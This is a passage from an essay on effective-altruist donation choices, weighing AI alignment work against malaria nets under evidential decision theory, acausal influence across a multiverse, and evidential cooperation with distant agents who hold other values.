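It is hard to say which of these is closer to the truth. On a planet without malaria, somebody could probably save children cheaply from something else. If the donor's choice is evidence about whether people fund proven help for those who need it now, nearly every inhabited planet may offer that option. The powerful AI systems that would make alignment work useful might be rarer, or most long-lived civilisations might eventually build them. A donor who knows this little should probably keep the multiplier near 1.

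Alignment work could also be easier on some planets than others. Suppose it does 8 times as much good as nets in half of the worlds that look like ours and 0.8 times as much in the other half, with nets equally good in both. The donor can't tell which kind of world Earth is, so their estimate for Earth should already be the average, 4.4. They need to adjust further for their copies only if these include people who have different evidence but would still make the same choice, perhaps because they all apply a rule like "fund the most neglected cause".

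### When more of the same good is worth less

So far, we have assumed that each life saved counts equally, however many others there are. Treutlein calls this kind of assumption additive separability, meaning that the total value is the sum of what each agent contributes. Total utilitarians accept it, but people who care about average well-being across the multiverse don't, and neither do people who think the millionth flourishing civilisation matters less than the first.

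A donor of this last kind values the long future of the kth surviving civilisation at 1/k of the value of the first. If a million civilisations each face a 5% risk of an AI takeover, 950,000 will survive. Alignment work that cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points everywhere saves another 100. Together, those 100 futures are worth about 100 ÷ 950,000, or roughly 0.0001, of the first civilisation's future. The same cut would be worth about as much if Earth were the only inhabited planet. Buying nets on all million planets, however, does a million times as much good as buying them on one.

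For this donor, the future generations that raised R to 550 or 55,000 now add almost nothing, but the people alive today still count in full, so R falls back to about 4.4. This drop comes from the size of the universe and has little to do with correlation. A donor who follows CDT and believes that the other 950,000 survivors exist would also value one more survivor at about a millionth as much as the first.

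### Correlated donors on the same planet

Some of the people whose choices resemble the donor's live on Earth and give to the same charities. Their choices affect the calculation differently from those of distant copies, because their money goes into the same two fields as the donor's and uses up the same opportunities.

A donor who thinks only about their own $5,000 needs to estimate the effect of the next dollar, but if their choice is evidence that another $500 million will move the same way, they need to estimate the average effect per dollar of that $500 million. The two estimates differ most in a neglected field, where the best opportunities run out sooner.

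To see how much this matters, suppose the world spends $100 million a year on alignment work and $1 billion on nets, and that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. (The budgets are invented.) Set the value of the next dollar at the earlier figures of $1,250 and $5,500 per life. If the choice moves X dollars in total, then

R = 0.44 × ln(1 + X ÷ $100 million) ÷ ln(1 + X ÷ $1 billion).

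| Money that moves with the choice | Lives saved by alignment work | Lives saved by nets | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 4 | 0.91 | 4.4 |
| $25 million | 17,900 | 4,500 | 4.0 |
| $100 million | 55,500 | 17,300 | 3.2 |
| $500 million | 143,000 | 73,700 | 1.9 |
| $1 billion | 192,000 | 126,000 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 369,000 | 436,000 | 0.85 |

Neglectedness matters less as X grows. When X reaches $10 billion, EDT favors nets while CDT still favors alignment work. The wager would then favor nets, because with 1% credence in EDT, the 67,000 extra lives saved by nets count for 670, compared with about 3 for alignment work under CDT.

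But few people giving $5,000 could believe that their choice moves close to $10 billion. If 10,000 similar donors have $5,000 each and r is 0.5, X is about $25 million and R falls only to 4.0. A large foundation whose reasoning other foundations share should take the effect more seriously. None of this depends on a multiverse, because if the same thing happens on a billion planets, the lives in both columns are multiplied by a billion and R doesn't change.

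The effect can also go the other way when a good comes only in large, indivisible amounts. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* discusses a voter in a safe state, where one more vote will almost certainly change nothing. Under EDT, the voter can also consider how similar people will vote, given that the voter turns out, and together those people may well decide the result. Even a very weak correlation can be enough. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if neither does, EDT favors cooperating whenever the chance that the players' choices match is above 50.05%.

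A new alignment laboratory might be similar. Suppose it needs at least $20 million to be of any use. Similar donors will give $5 million in total if this donor doesn't give, and $25 million if this donor does. Under CDT, a $5,000 gift would probably achieve nothing, while under EDT it is part of the $25 million that opens the laboratory. Correlation would then raise R, unless the near-term option also needed a minimum amount of money.

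### Donors who want to be fairly sure of helping

Copies can matter more to a donor who dislikes long odds. In the earlier example, spending $1 billion had a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a takeover, so a $5,000 donation would have a chance of about one in 2 billion.

The chance of preventing at least one takeover rises with the number of copies. If rN is 20 billion, the correlated donations prevent an expected ten takeovers across the multiverse, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance that they prevent none is 0.005%. A cautious donor who accepts EDT and cares equally about distant people then has much less reason to discount alignment work, so their R rises back towards 4.4.

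The outcomes aren't really independent, though. Alignment may be about equally hard everywhere, and people who reason alike will tend to make the same mistakes. If there is a 50% chance that this kind of research is useless in every world, then there is at least a 50% chance that all the copies' donations to it achieve nothing, however many copies there are. A cautious donor can therefore stop worrying about the one in 2 billion, but not about the 50% chance that the research is useless everywhere.

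### Infinitely many copies

If space is infinite and its contents vary randomly, the number of exact copies is infinite. The numerator and denominator of R are then both infinite, so R has no definite value. We can't even use ordinary arithmetic to show that giving infinitely many people ten doses each is better than giving them one each, since the total number of doses is infinite either way.

MacAskill and colleagues get around this with the philosopher Frank Arntzenius's rule, Expected Catching Up. Under this rule, one act is better than another if it has higher expected value within every sphere around you that is larger than some size. In the two-box example, taking only B is better under EDT, provided that large enough spheres always contain more players who choose as you do than players who do the opposite.

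The same method gives R a value of 4.4. Inside any sphere with n correlated donors, R is v_A(1 + rn) ÷ v_N(1 + rn). The shared factor (1 + rn) cancels, so R is 4.4 whatever the sphere's size. Bostrom's alternative is to use hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite quantities that can differ in size and be divided by one another. The shared factor cancels there too.

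The wager is much stronger in the infinite case, because the EDT stakes grow without limit as the sphere expands while the CDT stakes stay the same. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough for the wager to succeed, and the exact exchange rate between value under the two theories no longer matters, as long as it is finite.

Unfortunately, the growing sphere makes the result depend on where people are. If all the beneficiaries were rearranged, without changing how well off any of them is, so that the people saved by nets were packed more densely around the donor than the people saved by alignment work, the sphere method could give an R of 1, or 0.1, for the same lives. That conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both.

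Amanda Askell has shown that Pareto, combined with some other plausible assumptions, makes a great many pairs of infinite worlds incomparable, meaning that neither world is better and they aren't equally good. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager. For a donor who accepts incomparability instead, R under EDT may be undefined, in which case the infinite universe gives that donor no reason to favour either cause.

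### Fanaticism

It may seem absurd for someone's choice to depend on a theory they are almost certain is false. If the 10^16 future people all faced similar choices and r were 0.01 for each of them, a credence in EDT of about one in 880 trillion would be enough to settle what to choose in the two-box problem. The same kind of reasoning would lead someone to hand over their wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward.

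The example is extreme, however, and most people who have studied the question should be much less confident than that in CDT. Well-informed philosophers defend EDT, and a donor who gives it a 10% or 20% chance isn't basing the whole decision on a remote possibility, nor is a large universe a remote possibility.

A small r doesn't make the reasoning fanatical by itself. If r is 0.001 for each of a million agents, and they respond independently, then almost certainly about 1,000 of them will follow the donor. A 1 in 1,000 chance of influencing all million, and otherwise none, has the same average but will probably influence no one. Doubt about EDT creates a gamble of this second kind, because if EDT is wrong, none of the influence counts.

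Some people suggest handling such wagers with a leverage penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's prior probability in proportion to the influence it would give us. They reason that not everybody can be in a position to affect far more people than share that position. The penalty fits acausal influence badly, because the copies are all in the same position and each can regard the shared choice as its own.

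The dispute about fanaticism matters less for a choice between causes than it first appears. A donor who lets a tiny credence in EDT determine every decision gets an R of 4.4, and so does a donor who ignores all credences below 1%, provided their copies share their values and face the same options.

### Not knowing which way the influence goes

The factor 1 + rN is positive only if the agents who follow the donor do more good than harm. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of whatever the donor does. Others might make the same choice in pursuit of opposite values, like the evil twin. Suppose a share s of the N agents help the donor's values and the rest damage them equally. The factor becomes

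1 + rN(2s − 1).

With a trillion agents and an r of 0.01, the factor is 200 million if s is 51%, 1 if s is 50%, and about minus 200 million if s is 49%. A negative factor leaves the ratio at 4.4, but alignment work would then be 4.4 times as harmful as nets.

MacAskill and colleagues think there are many more correlated agents than anti-correlated ones, as people would expect unless they had a reason to consider themselves unusual. They also argue that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, so the stakes under EDT are very likely high in one direction or the other. But high stakes don't help the donor choose if their direction is unknown. If the donor thinks a surplus of helpers and an equal surplus of harmers are equally likely, the two possibilities cancel in expectation, and the wager gives no reason to prefer either cause.

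Some evidence breaks the tie and makes an s above 50% seem likely. The donor is one known example of an agent with both the donor's way of reasoning and the donor's values. Evolution may also push creatures toward similar basic preferences, so that most of them prefer happiness to suffering. This evidence only weakly supports any precise figure for s.

A donor who can't settle on any figure faces a deeper problem, which philosophers call cluelessness. Suppose they give a 10% chance to acausal influence being real. If it is, they know only that the act's expected value lies between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. If it isn't, they are confident that the act is worth 10^20. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives a range from about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50. The second case adds only 9 × 10^19, which is too little to visibly change the range. Because the range includes both negative and positive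 values, the donor still can't tell whether to act, despite being 90% confident that the act does good.

Giving the acausal case a single expected value instead of a range would end the paralysis, but acausal effects would then almost certainly determine the decision. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the value were close enough to zero for the 10^20 to determine it instead. The donor could also act as if only causal effects existed, because that is the case in which they know what to do. But someone who always did this would assume away every difficult possibility, including many that have nothing to do with decision theory. Or the donor could refuse to compare value across EDT and CDT and follow whichever theory seems more likely, which may avoid the problem but also gives up the wager.

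If a donor is sure that the factor is positive and the same for both causes, R is still 4.4, even if the donor has no idea whether the factor is a thousand or a trillion. The comparison between causes becomes unreliable if the factor might be negative, or if alignment work and nets have separate unknown effects. If each cause has its own range like the one above, almost any value of R is possible.

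### The effect on R

For donors who add up good across the universe, R stays the same when like-minded agents elsewhere are considered. It remains 4.4, or the larger figure that the donor's view of future generations supports. Correlated donors on Earth lower R slightly, to about 4.0 in the $25 million case, and copies in different circumstances could raise or lower it by a factor of perhaps two or three. Cautious donors who accept EDT should raise their R part of the way back to the figure for someone who maximises expected lives. For donors who give less weight to each additional surviving civilisation, most of the increase in R from future generations disappears, whichever decision theory they hold.

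## Cooperation with distant agents who hold other values

Accounting for like-minded donors elsewhere left R at 4.4. Those donors have nothing to offer one another because they already want the same thing. But if agents with different values can sometimes do a lot for each other's values while giving up little by their own, they would all be better off if everyone did so. According to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), a donor's willingness to help other values is evidence that distant agents are helping the donor's, which gives the donor a reason to help.

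### Why help a stranger's values

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld starts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which twenty people who reason alike can each add either $2 to everyone else's payoff or $5 to their own. If they all cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, compared with $5 if nobody does. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), cooperating is better whenever a player's acausal influence on each of the others is above 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds superrationality.

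The same structure appears in a multiverse if some distant agents reason as the donor does but want different things. Oesterheld thinks there must be many of them, because a way of making decisions doesn't dictate what to want. An agent who follows EDT could care about suffering, art or mathematics. (How strongly a donor's choice correlates with theirs is a separate question, and a hard one.)

The agents who help the donor needn't be the ones the donor helps. Suppose six players stand in a ring, and each can either give $5 to the next player or keep $2. Nobody can repay the player who gives to them. Yet under evidential decision theory (EDT) each should give, because giving is evidence that the player behind gives too. So a donor may have reason to promote the values of agents who could never do anything for Earth, as long as those agents also cooperate.

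### A trade between two values

Suppose the multiverse contains a million donors who care only about reducing suffering and a million who care only about creating flourishing lives. Each donor has used up the best opportunities for their own values, so their next gift would do 10 units of good by those values. Spent on the other group's cause, the same gift could do 30 units of good by that group's values. Let r, the acausal influence of one donor's choice on another's, be 0.01 for every pair of donors.

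A suffering-focused donor on Earth who gives to flourishing forgoes 10 units. About 10,000 like-minded donors elsewhere follow, which forgoes another 100,000. But about 10,000 flourishing-focused donors also switch to reducing suffering, and that adds 300,000:

0.01 × 1,000,000 × 30 − 10 × (1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000) = 199,990.

The sum is the same for a flourishing-focused donor, so both values gain. Under CDT the donor has simply thrown away 10 units.

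This calculation assumes that r is the same for both groups. If the donor's choice is much better evidence about like-minded people than about the other group, the losses grow relative to the gains. In this example, the trade stops being worthwhile once r for the other group falls below about a third of r for the donor's own group.

Oesterheld works out the extreme case, in which n agents all make the same choice. Each can create b_own units for their own values, or b_other units for each of k randomly chosen agents. If everyone helps, a given agent is among the beneficiaries of each choice with probability k/n, so over n choices they receive

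n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other.

Helping is better whenever this exceeds b_own. The number of agents has dropped out, and so has any special priority for one's own values.

### The compromise utility function

Real agents don't face matching choices. One may have a grant to give and another a legal system to design, so "do as I do" tells them very little. They could, however, adopt a shared goal, and Oesterheld proposes a compromise utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. The compromise adds together the functions of everyone who takes part, each multiplied by a weight:

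U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi supports making the compromise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Under the theorem, the compromise must take this form if it ranks one plan at least as highly as another whenever every agent likes the first at least as much as the second.

Cooperating agents should all use the same set of weights for everyone's values. Suppose two agents each give the other's values half the weight of their own, and each can create either 10 units of value for itself or 15 for the other. Each counts the 15 units as only 7.5, so both help themselves and get 10. If they weighted both sets of values equally, each would help the other and both would get 15.

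If values add up across places, each agent can maximise U in their own region without knowing what anyone else is doing. Some values don't add up. For example, someone who wants a proof of a conjecture to exist somewhere in the multiverse gains nothing from a second proof, so agents who wanted to help would have to coordinate on who looks for it.

Setting the weights is harder. Multiplying a utility function by 100 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, so adding raw utilities is meaningless until somebody fixes the scales. One could set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, but an agent who cares mostly about one very rare outcome would then get a utility near 0 in almost every decision. The compromise would hardly ever serve them, so they would have no reason to join. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain from cooperating, perhaps by scaling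 the utility functions so that they vary equally across the outcomes being considered. He has no formal proof that impartial weights are best, and he leaves open exactly how to define an equal gain.

### Bargaining without a table

Treutlein agrees that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum, but argues against setting the weights by a choice of scale, because this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He instead models ECL as a bargaining problem and suggests the Nash bargaining solution as the compromise. This is the outcome that maximises the product of each side's gains over what it would get without a deal (the disagreement point).

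In a hypothetical choice between two plans, the first gives one side 50 units more than it would get with no deal and the other side 5 fewer. The second gives each side 20 more. The first plan has the higher total gain, 45 units to 40, but the Nash bargaining solution selects the second because it excludes any plan that leaves either side worse off than no deal.

The model also covers agents who aren't sure what others value. Each agent's decision depends on how likely they think it is that a distant agent holds other values and would cooperate. Cooperation is worthwhile if the expected gains from such agents exceed the expected losses from like-minded agents who also compromise.

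One of Treutlein's toy models has square-root returns, which are easy to work through. Two values are at stake, every agent has one unit of resources, and spending x units on a value yields √x units of good. Let p be an agent's probability that any given distant agent holds the other value, and let p be the same for both sides. If everyone gives a share s to the other value, the expected good per distant agent is

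(1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s.

The best share is p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²).

| Probability that a distant agent holds the other value | Share given to the other value | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Halving the probability from 50% to 25% removes about seven-eighths of the gain, because each agent expects fewer partners and each partner gives less. With logarithmic returns, where the value of extra resources falls off faster, the gains shrink more slowly. A donor who thinks that agents who reason alike mostly want the same things should expect little from ECL, unless returns diminish steeply.

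It isn't clear what the disagreement point should be in the bargaining model, because the agents never bargain and so no talks can break down. It could be the outcome if each side pursues its own values. It could also be the outcome if each side chooses its fallback to improve its bargaining position, which amounts to making threats. Some agents can then end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values.

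EDT doesn't settle the matter either. Treutlein proves that any outcome everybody prefers to the uncooperative one can be an equilibrium, meaning that each agent's action is best given what it indicates about the others. Many compromises meet this condition, and the agents have to choose the same one without communicating. The Nash solution might be the obvious choice, but only for agents who know some bargaining theory and find the same axioms natural.

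A subgroup may also do better by leaving a compromise. If two groups cooperate on something a third dislikes, the third may be worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and there may be no stable compromise that makes up for this. Treutlein shows that when values add up across universes, a stable compromise always exists if any group that leaves must expect the response that is worst for it among those the others could sensibly choose for themselves. If the others would instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no stable compromise.

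### What a cooperator has to know

Oesterheld lists five conditions for an agent to take part:

- They care about the state of the world, and not only about their own acts or experiences.
- They care about places where other cooperators might live.
- Others can work out roughly what they value.
- Others have some power to advance it.
- Everyone gains if everyone cooperates.

Cooperation with distant agents who hold other values does not always benefit both sides. Nothing anyone does on Earth could help a species that cares only about its own members if those members can't exist under our physics. A civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want new theorems would probably find ours before we did. And if one ruler wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each has 100 tons of steel, neither gains if they each use the same amount of steel for the other's goal.

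A donor on Earth will have most trouble with the third condition, because we have never observed aliens. Human values may also be fragile, meaning that a future would lose most of its worth if it got one ingredient wrong, such as our dislike of endless repetition. Oesterheld replies that a cooperator isn't trying to benefit any particular species. A poor guess about one species' values is likely to help another if the values of evolved creatures lie close together, but even a close guess may help nobody if those values form small clusters far apart.

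*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes rules of thumb instead of trying to calculate the compromise. The simplest is to help other values when doing so sacrifices little and to avoid harming them for a small gain. In a fuller procedure, the donor considers only value systems that exist on Earth, weights them by how many influential people hold them and take ECL seriously, and corrects for accidents of history. The donor then drops projects on which two value systems would conflict and looks for work they are unusually well placed to do compared with other people on Earth. They might also set aside an hour a month to think about how to help a value system picked at random.

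Leaving out unfamiliar aliens loses less than one might expect, because each added value system brings more potential helpers but also gives the helpers more values to divide their attention among. CLR concludes that the wider scope ECL would give our decisions is not enough reason to wager on it. A donor can still wager on a broad view of who correlates with them if that view adds many agents who share the donor's values.

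People can also fool themselves about which rule they are following. A donor whose favourite project is popular may adopt the rule "support whatever most value systems like" because it suits them. Agents with unusual values wouldn't pick that rule, so the donor's following it is poor evidence that those agents will do anything for the donor. CLR calls this kind of self-deception superrationalizing. It thinks projects that several value systems already support are the safest place to start, though this disadvantages values that few projects serve. Overall, it isn't convinced that ECL has strong implications for what anyone should do.

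### Less fighting over whose values win

One implication that doesn't depend on knowing much about aliens is that people with universe-wide values should care less about which of those values prevails. Campaigning for one's own values is evidence that people with rival values are campaigning for theirs, on other planets if not on this one, and these efforts partly cancel out.

How much this matters depends on the correlation. Say a dollar of moral advocacy is worth 1 unit to the donor's side and costs the other side 1 unit, while a dollar spent on a shared project is worth 0.6 to each. Let ρ be how much evidence the donor's choice gives about the other side, as a fraction of the evidence it gives about their own. Then:

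- advocacy is worth 1 − ρ
- the shared project is worth 0.6 × (1 + ρ)

The shared project wins once ρ exceeds 0.25. At ρ = 0.1, advocacy is still ahead, by 0.9 to 0.66.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) probably has few consequences for the most important current struggles. Competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, isn't mainly about how to use the universe. A donor may care who wins because one side is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and ECL gives no reason to care less about that.

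A better case is longtermists who mainly want a flourishing future and those who mainly want to prevent suffering. Members of both groups have thought about ECL, and the argument for helping the other side looks much the same from either position. This gives some reason to expect their choices to be correlated. But a person's choice may be the best evidence about the choices of people who are similar to them in every way, including their values.

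If ρ is at least 0.1, which is a cautious guess, each group should give the other's values at least a tenth of the weight it gives its own. Suppose a suffering-focused donor can fund either a project worth 100 units by their own values or one worth 90 by their own and 200 by the other group's. At a weight of 0.1, the second project scores 110, so the donor should fund it. Flourishing-focused donors could make a similar concession by funding work to make AI failures less horrible, even if it doesn't make them less likely. Oesterheld sees this as a fairly cooperative kind of AI safety, since very different value systems agree about which futures are terrible. But he doubts it will be a top priority, partly because concrete work on it has proved difficult.

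### More weight on widely shared values

If many distant agents share one of a donor's concerns and few share another, the more widely shared concern becomes more attractive because everybody can work on it and benefit.

Suppose a donor wants a rich, distinctively human future and also wants less suffering. 1,000 distant agents share the donor's picture of a good future, with an r of 0.01, and 10,000 share the concern about suffering. The larger group resembles the donor less, so its average r is only 0.005. Working towards the good future then corresponds to 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 others doing the same, while working against suffering corresponds to 10,000 × 0.005 = 50. ECL therefore multiplies the value of suffering-focused work, relative to the alternative, by five.

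The factor of five rests on two guesses, and the argument has other weaknesses. Oesterheld notes that some agents may care almost exclusively about their unusual values, either permanently or until those values are sufficiently satisfied. These agents would lose from a shift towards common concerns and might not cooperate. Happiness, knowledge and freedom could also be common concerns. If distant agents value a flourishing human civilisation nearly as much as they dislike suffering, most of the multiplier disappears.

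### Which motives for near-term giving can take part

Whether evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) favours malaria nets depends on why the donor buys them, even though nearly everyone who cares about others regards the suffering and early death they prevent as bad. Distant agents can reciprocate only by advancing, where they live, something the donor cares about.

| Why the donor buys nets | Could distant agents advance this? |
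|---|---|
| Suffering and early death are bad wherever they happen | Yes, by preventing them where they live |
| People who exist anyway matter more than people who might never exist | Yes, if the donor applies this everywhere |
| People on Earth, or these children in particular, come first | No |
| The donor has a duty to share their own wealth | Only if the donor also wants others to fulfil such duties |
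| The donor wants their own gift to have helped someone | No |

A donor who cares only about people on Earth is like a distant species that cares only about its own members. No distant agent can help people on Earth, so evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) gives this donor no reason to change anything. Cooperators elsewhere also have no reason to serve the donor's local loyalties, except where helping the same people also serves a wider value.

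Many people's feelings about what happens nearby differ from their views about what should happen far away, and only the latter matter for ECL. A donor moved by a photograph of one child may also believe that no child anywhere should die of a preventable disease, and that belief is relevant to ECL. A donor with mixed values could set aside a share of their budget for such beliefs, much as Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews, and let ECL guide only that share.

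Even for donors who qualify, the case for nets doesn't automatically become stronger relative to alignment work. Preventing an AI takeover also prevents early deaths, so for a donor who counts only lives saved, both options in R provide the same widely shared good. R also stays the same under a proposal of Toby Ord's that Oesterheld discusses. Charities on opposite sides of a dispute such as gun control could take money from spending that would otherwise cancel out and give it to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. If two equally matched campaigns each gave up $1 million, they could save about 360 lives with nets or, on the earlier assumptions, 1,600 through alignment work, so R is still 4.4.

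Oesterheld also discusses increasing people's capabilities, such as through health or education. Someone who doesn't share the recipients' goals could still want this if cooperators elsewhere share them. But he doubts it will often be among the best options. The case for helping animals might be stronger. An outsider with no attachment to our species might judge humanity largely by how it treats weaker creatures, and a donor could take that as a reason to move some near-term giving from people to farm animals.

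Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) might affect who does the work more than which work is best. Someone who has spent twenty years on malaria but now cares most about the far future may have more to offer by continuing to work on malaria. They would be serving other people's values, expecting that AI researchers elsewhere in the multiverse who sympathize with near-term causes are likewise staying in AI research.

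### Shaping how AI systems cooperate

Future decision-makers will be better placed to act on ECL than anyone alive now, because they will know more about which values exist elsewhere and may be deciding how to use entire galaxies. Most of the work that ECL suggests is therefore about influencing them. Oesterheld thinks that research on decision theory, and on how to build AI systems that reason well about it, could be among the most effective work altruists have considered. He prefers this to programming an AI to serve our best guess at alien values. If ECL is a mistake, such an AI would devote the future's resources to other values and gain nothing in return, whereas an AI that reasons well about decision theory could notice the mistake.

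Ordinary alignment still matters even if any AI with the right decision theory would join the same compromise, because the compromise depends on what its members want. If m equally powerful civilisations take part, each one that gives its AI the right values shifts the goals of all m AIs by 1/m. The total effect is m × 1/m = 1, the same as if each AI served only its makers. Cooperation adds further gains, which on the square-root figures above would make a well-aligned future worth between 0.6% and 41% more.

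Developers could also try to make AI systems that turn out misaligned more likely to look for mutually beneficial arrangements with any civilisation they meet or reason about. Without ECL, a donor would value this work mainly for its effects on humanity and out of direct concern for the aliens. With ECL, good treatment of aliens here is also evidence that the donor's values are treated well elsewhere. A rough guess is that this makes the work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable as it would be without ECL. Nobody has shown that present methods can reliably give a misaligned system this trait.

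Most questions about ECL can wait for wiser people, but a few mistakes might be irreversible. An agent might rush to commit to a tough bargaining position before others do, or it might learn too much too soon. A puzzle from Oesterheld illustrates how information can destroy a trade. Two agents will each control a distant cake machine, and each can send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. One values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Neither knows which flavour the machines make.

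Suppose two agents each have a cake of the same unknown flavour, and one prefers vanilla while the other prefers strawberry. If both flavours are equally likely, an agent who keeps their own cake expects 1.5 units of value. If they agree to give both cakes to whoever likes the flavour more, each expects 2.2. Once they learn that the flavour is vanilla, the strawberry lover would get nothing by keeping the agreement and 1 unit by backing out. An AI that investigates its own bargaining position early could lose trades in the same way, unless it has already committed to them or follows a decision theory that sticks to the plan it would have chosen before it knew its position.

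It is less clear whether having more people work on this would help. Careless work could cause the premature commitments it is meant to prevent, and Treutlein notes that promoting ECL might worsen other risks from advanced AI. The broader goal is for civilisation to become good enough at philosophy to handle such questions while AI transforms it. This goal was already a good one before anyone thought of ECL, and efforts to attract people to work on it have had little success so far.

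### Universes that specialise

The gains could be much larger than 41% if universes differ in what they can produce efficiently. Suppose people in our universe want widgets, but a unit of resources here makes either 1 widget or 10 diamonds. People in another universe want diamonds, but a unit of resources there makes either 1 diamond or 10 widgets. Each side gets 1 unit of what it values if each universe produces what its own inhabitants want, and 10 units if each produces what it makes most efficiently. Nothing crosses between the universes, so this works only for people who care that the goods they value exist, even if they can't have them.

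On this view, a mature civilisation would work out what cooperators elsewhere value, perhaps by simulating other universes, and then fill most of its space with whichever of those things its own universe is best suited to producing. Our descendants might therefore devote whole galaxies to something they have no particular interest in.

The comparison with a market is inexact because the agents would maximise a joint utility function, not exchange goods at a price. If everyone's values converge on reflection, there is nothing to trade. A sceptic can also ask how anyone would know that the other universes exist, let alone what their inhabitants want. Another objection is that societies that give up what they value for unseen partners may do worse than their neighbours and become rare.

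Such cooperation could raise the value of reaching the stage at which this specialisation is possible, but it gives present-day donors no reason to make "diamonds". If only a well-aligned future could take part and everything in it were worth ten times as much, an R of 550 would rise to about 5,500. The idea is speculative, and this figure is an upper bound because misaligned systems might also trade, and some of what they bought could be good by our standards.

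### The effect on R

ECL leaves R at 4.4 for a donor who cares only about people on Earth, because that donor can't take part in the trade. R also stays at 4.4 for a donor who counts the deaths of existing people equally everywhere, because the same good is on both sides of the ratio.

For a donor who also values future generations, ECL can lower R. Take the donor whose R was 550 because they expected later centuries to carry a 1% risk of extinction each. If ECL makes preventing present deaths and suffering five times as valuable, and leaves a distinctively human future as it was, only the 4.4 that comes from people alive now keeps pace with nets. The rest shrinks by a factor of five:

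4.4 + (545.6 ÷ 5) ≈ 114.

If a fifth of the value of future generations also lies in things that distant agents widely share, R is about 200.

The work on AI cooperation has the opposite effect. Suppose it accounts for a tenth of the value of a well-chosen alignment portfolio. Making that tenth 1.5 to 10 times as valuable multiplies the portfolio's value by 1.05 to 1.9, so 550 would become roughly 580 to 1,050. Leaving aside the more speculative gains from specialisation, ECL could therefore raise or lower R by a factor of five at most for these donors. A donor who doubts the correlation with other values, or who follows CDT and gives EDT no weight, should keep their original R.

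## How far our choices are evidence about agents with different values

The effect of ECL on R depends on how much evidence a donor's choice provides about people with other values, compared with people who already agree with the donor, and nobody has measured this.

Let w be how much evidence the donor's choice gives about agents with other values, as a fraction of the evidence it gives about agents with the same values. (This is ρ in the moral advocacy example.) If w is 1, the choice is equally good evidence about both groups. If w is 0, a donor's generosity is evidence only that people who share their values are being generous too.

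### The smallest w at which cooperation pays

Suppose a million distant agents share the donor's values, another million hold different ones, and r is 0.01 for the like-minded agents. Each cooperative act by the donor or a like-minded agent sets the donor's values back by 1 unit, and the same act by an agent in the other group advances them by 5. If the donor cooperates, about 10,000 like-minded agents also cooperate, which sets their shared values back by 10,001 units.

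At w = 0.3, about 3,000 agents in the other group also cooperate. That adds 15,000 units, so the donor should cooperate. At w = 0.1, only 1,000 of them do, which adds 5,000 units, so the donor should stick to their own values.

For a cost c, a benefit b and N agents in each group, cooperation pays when

w × rN × b > c × (1 + rN).

If rN is large, the donor's own act hardly matters and the condition becomes w × b > c. With c = 1, the break-even w is 0.5 when b = 2, 0.2 when b = 5, and 0.01 when b = 100. The earlier trade between suffering-focused and flourishing-focused donors would fail even if w were 0.3.

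A bigger universe doesn't help here, although it does in the evidentialist's wager. The losses and the gains both grow with N, so a donor with a w of 0.1 loses more. The ratio of agents with other values to like-minded ones does matter. If the former were ten times as common, a w of 0.1 would be more than enough, provided they all wanted the same thing and didn't have to divide their help among ten sets of values.

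A donor may also doubt that the correlation exists. *Appendix*, a companion note to a post on superrational cooperation, works through this for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice assigns probability α to their choices being linked, so that Bob does whatever she does. If they aren't linked, he cooperates with some fixed probability Γ. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 4 and 1), Alice should cooperate whenever α is above 1/3, whatever Γ is. This is the same rule as before, since cooperating lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 3.

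If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 5, the threshold becomes (Γ + 1) ÷ (Γ + 3), which is 1/3 if an unlinked Bob always defects and 1/2 if he always cooperates. Γ matters here because what Alice gains from Bob's cooperation now depends on her own choice. Donors whose values add up across the universe gain the same from others' cooperation whatever they choose, so they don't need to guess what uncorrelated agents do. If they think w has a 10% chance of being 1 and a 90% chance of being 0, they can use the average, 0.1.

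### The argument reads the same from either side

As with flourishing-focused and suffering-focused donors, the main reason to expect a high w is that the argument for cooperating doesn't depend on any particular values. A donor who accepts it therefore has some evidence of how convincing it is to people in general.

Oesterheld illustrates this with a donation game in which twenty sadists play for hours of torturing someone. If they reason alike, each does best by cooperating, although a decent onlooker would want them to defect. He also notes that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, have very different values but agree that decision theory should take account of more than causation. He accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated to some extent, but thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make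 ECL much less relevant.

He also isn't worried that most agents are probably uncorrelated with us. Even if 99.99% of them are, a 1% influence on each of a billion others would still mean 10 million more cooperators. But this doesn't show that w is high. If nearly all of those 10 million share the donor's values, their cooperation mostly adds to what those values lose.

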